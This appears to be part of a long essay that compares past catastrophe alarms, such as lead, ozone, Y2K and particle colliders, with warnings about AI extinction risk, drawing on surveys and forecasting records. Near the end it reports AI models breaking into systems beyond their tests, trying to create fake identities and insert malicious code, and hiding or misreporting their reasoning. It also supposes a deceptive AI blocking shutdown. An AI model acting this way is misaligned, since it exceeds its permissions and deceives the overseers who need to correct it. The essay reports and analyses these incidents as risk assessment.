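People who stood to gain from denying the danger were wrong about lead and ozone but right about the two colliders and nanotechnology. People who stood to gain from the alarm were wrong about the Y2K collapse and the earthquake. Hardly anyone stood to gain much from either side of the famine debate. Distrusting whoever stood to gain therefore gives the right answer in four of the eight cases, the wrong one in three, and no answer on famine. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* reports that in virtually all the cases the agency reviewed, companies thought it profitable to carry on with a harmful product. But the introduction to the agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) explains that most of those cases were true warnings that nobody acted on, so they can't show whether the motive is any rarer when an alarm is false. Motives are more useful for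 deciding how far to trust a denial. They can also change, as when makers of CFCs became content to close old factories once they had time to profit from substitutes.

A fixed date is a useful but imperfect sign of a false alarm. The predictions of Y2K collapse, famine and the earthquake all had one, and neither vindicated alarm had an exact date. But the false alarms about colliders and runaway matter had no fixed date, and the sound warnings about business software did. Their date, the year 2000, came from the software fault itself, whereas nothing in Ehrlich's doubling times required famine in the 1970s.

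Evidence from nature or earlier experience counted against five of the false alarms: the two collider fears, runaway matter, the earthquake and, by late 1999, the Y2K collapse. No such evidence counted against the ozone alarm, which was vindicated. But none counted against the failed famine forecast either, because no earlier test existed. Such evidence is useful only if it would have revealed the harm, and the case of lead shows how it can be misused. In 1925 an Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of public use should have revealed any poisoning. But nobody was looking for slight damage, and two years was too short a time for it to build up.

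An alarm that depends on several unproved conditions gives reason for doubt, as those about strangelets, black holes and nanomachines did. Having few conditions doesn't make an alarm credible, though, since the false alarms about famine, the earthquake, polywater and a Y2K collapse needed only about two each. The count also depends on how the argument is divided into steps. The ozone theory has at least four, but laboratory measurements already supported most of them. It was still possible that something unknown removed CFCs lower in the atmosphere, or that some other reaction stopped the chlorine from destroying ozone.

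The two markers that best separate false alarms from vindicated ones are whether new measurements strengthened the claim and whether experts who examined it moved towards it. Both sort every case correctly, but only after years, except that nanomachines offered little to measure.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, both former US National Security Council officials, offer a more elaborate scheme in their book *Warnings* (2017). In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke traces it to noticing that investigations after disasters often find an expert who saw the event coming and whom officials ignored. Clarke and Eddy call these people Cassandras, after the prophetess in Greek myth whom nobody believed.

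The questions in Clarke's scheme cover the warner, the decision makers, the predicted event and the critics, according to Big Think. The scheme has 24 factors, which make up a "Cassandra coefficient", according to a review from NDU Press (2017). One factor is "initial occurrence syndrome", meaning that the predicted event has never happened before. Two others are that no official has clear responsibility for acting and that officials have too many other problems to deal with. Clarke also thinks that people with a genuine warning give their data to other experts and ask them to find a mistake, MIT News reports. In Big Think's *How Some People Predict Disasters before They Happen*, he says the scheme can begin to separate those who are right from "Chicken Little".

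Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) grants that Clarke and Eddy are better than average at choosing warnings to investigate, but doubts that they have explained how they do it. A likely reason is that they drew their 24 factors from actual disasters, such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Without a comparison group of false warnings, they couldn't tell whether any factor is more common among true ones.

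Several of the factors fit the false alarms just as well. No collider had ever destroyed a planet, and no court would take responsibility for judging whether CERN's might. Wagner asked physicists to check his fear of black holes, and Browning's main scientific supporter called for a proper investigation. Many of the factors explain why officials ignore warnings, including false ones.

The second half of the book is a fairer test, because it covers warnings that were still unresolved in 2017, including those about pandemics and artificial intelligence. COVID-19 appeared less than three years later. This supports the scheme only slightly, because specialists had been expecting a pandemic for decades.

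### What people could have scored beforehand

The same criticism applies to the eight markers in the table, because they also come from cases with known outcomes. One remedy is to score each alarm using only what people knew before the question was settled.

The warner's credentials and motives, the mechanism and any fixed date were clear as soon as an alarm was raised, but they did little to separate false alarms from vindicated ones. Before the outcome was known, people could also look for natural tests of the claim and count the unproved conditions it depended on. Physicists made the cosmic-ray argument before RHIC ran, and the panel that examined Browning checked his earlier dates six weeks before the date that made him famous.

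Measurements and expert opinion are harder to score early, when the two can disagree. In October 1965, Patterson's case for contamination was good and getting stronger. He had the isotope evidence and some Greenland ice that showed lead increasing in recent decades, and he was planning to collect samples in Antarctica. But nobody had measured harm at ordinary doses, and most toxicologists who read his paper were hostile.

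The most useful early sign is a prediction that people can check before the disaster. Rowland and Molina's theory implied a particular amount of CFC at each height, and balloon measurements confirmed it within about a year. Patterson's theory implied that old ice should contain much less lead than recent snow, and it did. The false alarms did worse on comparable checks. Thoroughly cleaned tubes produced only ordinary water, and Browning's earlier dates had about as many earthquakes as expected by chance. Searches at older accelerators found no strangelets, and India had a record wheat harvest the same spring *The Population Bomb* appeared. The comparable check for black holes, looking for their decay in the LHC's collisions, required running the machine that people feared.

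Three other markers are still useful in a weaker form. A natural test that showed no harm counts against an alarm if it could have revealed the harm. A long list of unproved conditions behind an alarm is a reason to doubt it, but a short list means little. Experts' judgement is good evidence if they have studied the mechanism and don't depend on people with something to lose.

Eight chosen cases are very weak support for any of this. Someone who called every alarm false would get six of them right. Suppose instead that a worthless marker picks two of the eight at random. Eight cases contain 28 possible pairs, so it has a 1 in 28 chance of picking exactly lead and ozone. If eight such markers are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

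1 − (27/28)⁸ ≈ 25%

The two vindicated alarms also share features unrelated to whether they were correct. Both concerned a product already on sale that left a slowly accumulating residue, which chemists could measure in the air. The markers may therefore be more useful for identifying pollution than for identifying true alarms, and a sound warning about something sudden or entirely new might score badly on all of them.

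Even the better markers would have misled people at certain moments. In the summer of 1969, polywater's newly measured spectrum matched no known substance. In 1974, high food prices and famine in Bangladesh seemed to support the Paddocks. Following the experts in 1972 would have meant accepting the academy's report on lead, and in 1983 the absence of a trend in ozone would have seemed reassuring. Waiting for better evidence also did harm. Nriagu estimates that American engines burned more than six million tons of lead between 1926 and 1985.

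## Whether the record is a reason to doubt AI risk

People who cite past false alarms against warnings about AI are relying on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most outsider alarms about catastrophe prove false.
2. The warning that AI could destroy humanity is an outsider alarm.
3. So, without other evidence, that warning deserves a low probability.

The first premise is probably true, although nobody knows whether one such alarm in ten is right or one in a thousand. Even then, the conclusion is only a starting point. Someone who starts at 1% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11 to reach 10%, and someone who starts at 0.1% would need a ratio of 111:

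(1 ÷ 99) × 11 = (1 ÷ 999) × 111 = 1 ÷ 9, or a probability of 10%

Two people can therefore agree about the evidence on AI and still reach very different estimates.

### Two sceptical arguments that don't fit together

Pinker places the fear of AI in a tradition of doomsday prophecy that goes back to the Hebrew prophets. He thinks the tradition lasts partly because people who spread fear seem serious and responsible, while measured people seem complacent. He grants that the Y2K panic doesn't make every warning a false alarm, but he gives two reasons for doubting this one. People who fear that an AI would seek power, he argues, confuse intelligence with dominance, which go together in humans but need not in a designed machine. People who fear that an AI would cause havoc while pursuing a harmless goal must assume, he says, that engineers could build an all-powerful machine but would give it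 control without testing it, and that such a brilliant machine would make elementary mistakes about what people wanted.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write AI as Normal Technology, argue that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are guesses and that governments should not act on them. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting past cases or by using a well-tested theory. Astronomers can do both for asteroids, since they have counted thousands of small impacts and can use physics to relate them to large ones. In their view, AI forecasters have neither comparable cases nor a well-tested theory. They think that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

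These arguments don't fit together well. If AI is too unusual for past cases to supply a probability, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, then their reasoning undermines not only an estimate of 10% but also any inference from false alarms like Y2K to an estimate near zero. One reader replied that such deep uncertainty should also prevent anyone from saying confidently that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to limit others' freedom, which is a defensible principle of government but not evidence that the danger is small.

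*Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (Kohout, 2026), a more recent sceptical essay, traces the headlines about extinction to ideologies common in the technology industry. Those ideologies may help explain why people believe the warning, but it could be true even if people believe it for bad reasons.

### Coffee, and the choice of a class

The writer Scott Alexander has answered a popular version of the argument, which he nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse" and which holds that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe. Alexander replies that people also worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. To use false alarms as a rule of thumb, someone would have to show that they are more common than neglected dangers, which he thinks is close to impossible. He admits that his own side makes the same mistake. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who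 warns of the danger, likes to point out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Few people doubted what this example shows, which is that experts can be wrong about what is impossible.

Alexander is right about single examples, especially when someone has gone looking for them, but his reply is weaker against a fair count of alarms. For instance, health departments found a raised cancer rate in only 13% of the clusters they examined for worried residents. Such figures give some reason to doubt similar alarms.

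It is harder to decide which alarms are similar to the one about AI. Prophecies of the end of the world suggest a starting probability close to zero, while more than half of Mazur's health warnings were valid. People who fear AI often prefer a third comparison, with the arrival of a more capable species, because many large animals died out after humans reached their continents. Both sides can therefore choose a comparison that supports their view.

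AI risk should be compared with past alarms that resemble it in ways that affect whether an alarm is true, not just in tone or subject. It matters more whether specialists have examined the danger and what they concluded. Specialists rejected the alleged danger from both colliders, but AI specialists have not reached a similar verdict about AI.

### Who raises the alarm now

For many years the second premise was roughly true. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control, but the people who campaigned on the danger in the 2000s, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the self-taught theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, were mostly outside machine learning. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 because some people worried about the risk while others ignored it or considered it science fiction (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*,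 2016).

By 2023 many insiders had joined them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 proposal to halt the race to build such systems, cites a 2023 statement in which hundreds of prominent people compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who put it at 10 to 25%.

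The warnings became more urgent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at its rival OpenAI. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Days later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill every human within ten years at more than one in ten. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes how his estimate spread worldwide. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, so his figure mainly concerns systems not yet built. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers's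 *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a similar mood among staff, based on more than two dozen sources. Many no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. This is good evidence of serious concern inside the companies. But people who talk to journalists may be more worried than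 their colleagues, and someone can think a model is unsafe to release without expecting it to kill everyone.

Surveys depend less on who chooses to speak out. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. A minority of very high answers raised the mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticized the survey, and *AI as Normal Technology* notes the complaint that people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Wording can also change the answers a great deal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that two ways of asking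 when machines could do all human work produced median answers more than 69 years apart. The surveyors reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 5% median for extremely bad outcomes held up across differently worded questions.

Later surveys suggest that concern has not faded. The organizers summed up their 2024 results in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In another survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

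Prominent researchers still disagree about AI risk. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for the same line of work, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate as 20%, Hinton's as 10 to 20% and LeCun's as below 0.01%. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. The more than 100 experts behind the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also differed over how severe the risks might become.

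The second premise is now false in its simple form, because many of the main promoters of the alarm work in the field. Their expertise covers only part of the question, though. Machine learning researchers know how to build and test models, but whether governments, companies and armies could contain a hostile one also depends on politics and security. Insiders can be wrong too, as the food experts of 1959 were about India. People who expect AI to be enormously powerful are also more likely to become AI researchers.

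For these reasons, the insiders' concern should raise one's estimate of the risk, but perhaps not by much. Suppose researchers become this worried three times as often when a danger is real as when it is not. Their concern would then raise an initial estimate of 1% to about 3%. A much higher or lower estimate would require evidence about the danger itself.

### AI on the eight markers

Eight features seemed worth comparing across true and false alarms, but only a few were much use before the outcome was known. The AI warning does not closely match either group.

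| Marker | The AI alarm in late 2026 | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Specified mechanism | Yes, and tests have shown parts of it | Little by itself |
| Natural test | None | Nothing either way |
| Unproved conditions | About four, all contested | Some doubt |
| New measurements | Strengthened the early steps | Some support |
| Experts who examined it | Divided, with many moving towards it | Some support |
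| Warners' credentials | Leading computer scientists as well as outsiders | Little |
| Who stood to gain | AI companies, from both alarm and denial | Little |
| Fixed date | None for the general warning, but some versions have one | Doubt about the dated versions |

Physicists could answer fears about particle colliders by pointing to billions of years of natural cosmic-ray collisions, but there has been no similar natural test of machines more capable than people. Years of ordinary AI use without a catastrophe can't take the place of that test, because the warning concerns more capable systems than those people have been using. The lack of a natural test doesn't support the alarm, though, since the famine forecasts also lacked one and proved overblown.

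**The mechanism has been partly observed.** Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into internal systems during testing and then hacked into the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. It also reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cybersecurity tests. The models tried to create fake online identities and insert malicious code into a real software project. The institute said no harm resulted. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

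These incidents are like the balloon flights of 1975, which confirmed only an early step in the ozone theory. The tests show that models sometimes act against their developers' wishes and reach systems outside the test, but not that a model could defeat a determined human response or would try to.

AI would cause a permanent catastrophe only if it became powerful enough to overcome human resistance and acted against human interests, and if people failed to stop it in time and could not recover afterwards. Each of these four conditions is contested. But they are also connected, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent could understate the risk. For example, a more capable system would probably be better at avoiding detection. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

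Pinker was right that engineers would test their systems, and these tests caught problems before wider release. But he assumed that testing would come before an AI had a chance to do damage, whereas these models reached real computers during the tests. The results give less support to his point about elementary misunderstandings. When the institute asked the most active model about attacking a real person's project, it often answered that this would be harmful, yet telling it during the test that the target was real did not reduce the attacks. A model can apparently recognize harm and cause it anyway. Because this doesn't require a lust for power, the incidents give little support to the fear of a domineering AI.

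Motives are a poor guide to who is right about AI risk, because AI companies can gain from both alarm and reassurance. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, though Coxon denied that the warnings were a marketing stunt. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to impress investors while assuring governments that their models were acceptably safe. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August, while Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. A researcher named Marks told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

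Most people who warn about AI claim only that the danger will grow as AI improves. The record of dated prophecies is a reason to be more doubtful of a claim with a deadline, such as that AI could kill everyone by 2030. If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, that will count against the short deadline much more than against the general warning.

### What forecasters' records can tell us

Superforecasters, people with unusually good records on questions about politics and world events, tend to give low estimates of extinction risk. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought some of them together with AI experts for a tournament that lasted months. AI as Normal Technology reports the groups' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

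| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The participants had money to gain by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

Philip Tetlock, whose research gave superforecasters their name, defends using base rates even for events that look unique. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, would have been the first of its kind, but a forecaster could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. A forecaster who uses base rates for human extinction will start with a very low probability, because humans have never died out and people have often predicted that they would. Starting low is reasonable, but the method depends on how well the past cases match the new one.

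The same habit of expecting the future to resemble the past has misled superforecasters about AI's abilities. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024 the median AI researcher had expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a mathematical problem as hard as the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of them in September 2026, and Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician has used an unreleased version of Claude to prove another, the Riemann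 hypothesis.

Other scorecards are less one-sided. The research group Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most tests of AI ability. Forecasters expected models to solve 40% of the problems on a very hard mathematics test, and the best score was 40.7%. On a hacking test, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. People who are worried about AI have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast how long a software task AI could handle by the end of the year. Less than two months later, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). But *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years, was too fast. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had run at about 65% of its pace.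 They later raised the figure to about 75%.

These results say much more about capabilities than about catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe depends on at least three others:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(loss of control, given powerful AI) × P(permanent harm, given loss of control)

Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% estimate assumed a 50% chance that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. If its arrival were now certain, correcting that number alone would only double the estimate, to 0.76%. Faster progress could also leave less time to learn how to control AI, which would raise the probability of disaster if it arrives, but no benchmark measures by how much.

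There is also evidence that AI abilities don't translate directly into effects on the world. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. The failed climate forecasts went wrong at a similar step, when they inferred the consequences for people from a physical change. But slow economic effects are only modestly reassuring about loss of control, because a model would not need to be widely used in the economy to break into important computers.

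No forecaster has a useful record on extinction itself. *AI as Normal Technology* gives a thought experiment about two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell with confidence which was better. A good record therefore can't show whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. AI forecasting systems face a related problem. They now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds.

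### How good is the comparison with Y2K?

Y2K is a better comparison for AI than most false alarms, because the danger came from software and many of those who warned of it were specialists. It supports the sceptics in one important way, since programmers were right about the fault but many experts badly misjudged its consequences. Before thorough testing, they expected embedded chips to fail thousands of times more often than they did, and they underestimated how easily people could work around a broken machine. AI researchers may similarly understand their models better than they understand the institutions that would have to respond.

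The comparison with Y2K is less comforting in other ways. Y2K programmers knew what the fault was, when it would strike and how to repair it. Mills reports that researchers have found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced AI models. AI models also keep becoming more capable, whereas the date fault stayed the same while people searched for it. Accounting programs could not detect that they were being tested and behave better as a result. Sources told Mills that the most advanced AI models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it.

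Fixing faults as they appear worked for most small businesses in 2000, but this approach depends on people noticing a failure while they can still repair it. The hospital computer in Sheffield produced wrong results that went unnoticed for more than four months because they looked normal, and a deceptive AI would be hard to catch for the same reason. If it also stopped people from shutting it down, they might have no chance to fix anything. Smaller AI failures, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, are much more like the ordinary Y2K faults.

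By late 1999, test results had made many specialists less worried about Y2K, whereas many AI researchers have become more worried about AI over several years of testing.

Y2K was only partly a false alarm. Repairs to large organizations' business software prevented real trouble, but much of the checking of offices and small firms was a waste. If AI is like Y2K, it makes sense to protect critical systems, test before assuming the worst, and ignore predictions that civilization will end.

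### Doubting the alarm and still building carefully

Someone can doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still want companies to build it cautiously, because how likely a danger is and what evidence a builder should provide before going ahead are separate questions. Calogero and Kent, for example, asked for stricter checks on the Brookhaven collider without predicting a disaster.

The superforecasters' low estimate shows how far the two questions can diverge. A 0.38% chance of extinction between late 2022 and 2100 averages out at:

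0.0038 ÷ 78 years ≈ 0.00005, or about 1 in 20,000 a year

The British nuclear waste rules that Kent cited allowed at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. So a forecaster who thinks AI extinction very unlikely may still put the risk far above what regulators accept elsewhere. AI as Normal Technology argues that even the superforecasters may have greatly overestimated the risk. If so, the gap is smaller, but nobody has shown that the risk is low enough to meet the nuclear waste standard.

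Unlike outsiders, builders can also run tests, limit what a model can access and increase its capabilities in small steps, much as Plaga suggested for the LHC. Leaded petrol shows the danger of making critics prove harm while the industry controls most of the research. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their unreleased models, so it would be unreasonable to put the whole burden of proof on outsiders.

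Caution can also do harm by delaying useful medicines and other benefits, and a company that stops alone may lose ground to a more reckless one. AI as Normal Technology opposes restrictions on AI development and expects them to increase the risk. It favours policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Better security for computer networks would be one such policy, and it would also be useful to people who think the risk is 10%. Stopping development altogether would sacrifice much more, so justifying it requires a higher estimate of the danger or stronger evidence that a pause would reduce it.

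Pinker also worries that constant talk of doom makes people fatalistic. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. That is a good reason to avoid telling the public that disaster is certain, but it doesn't justify engineers skipping safety tests.
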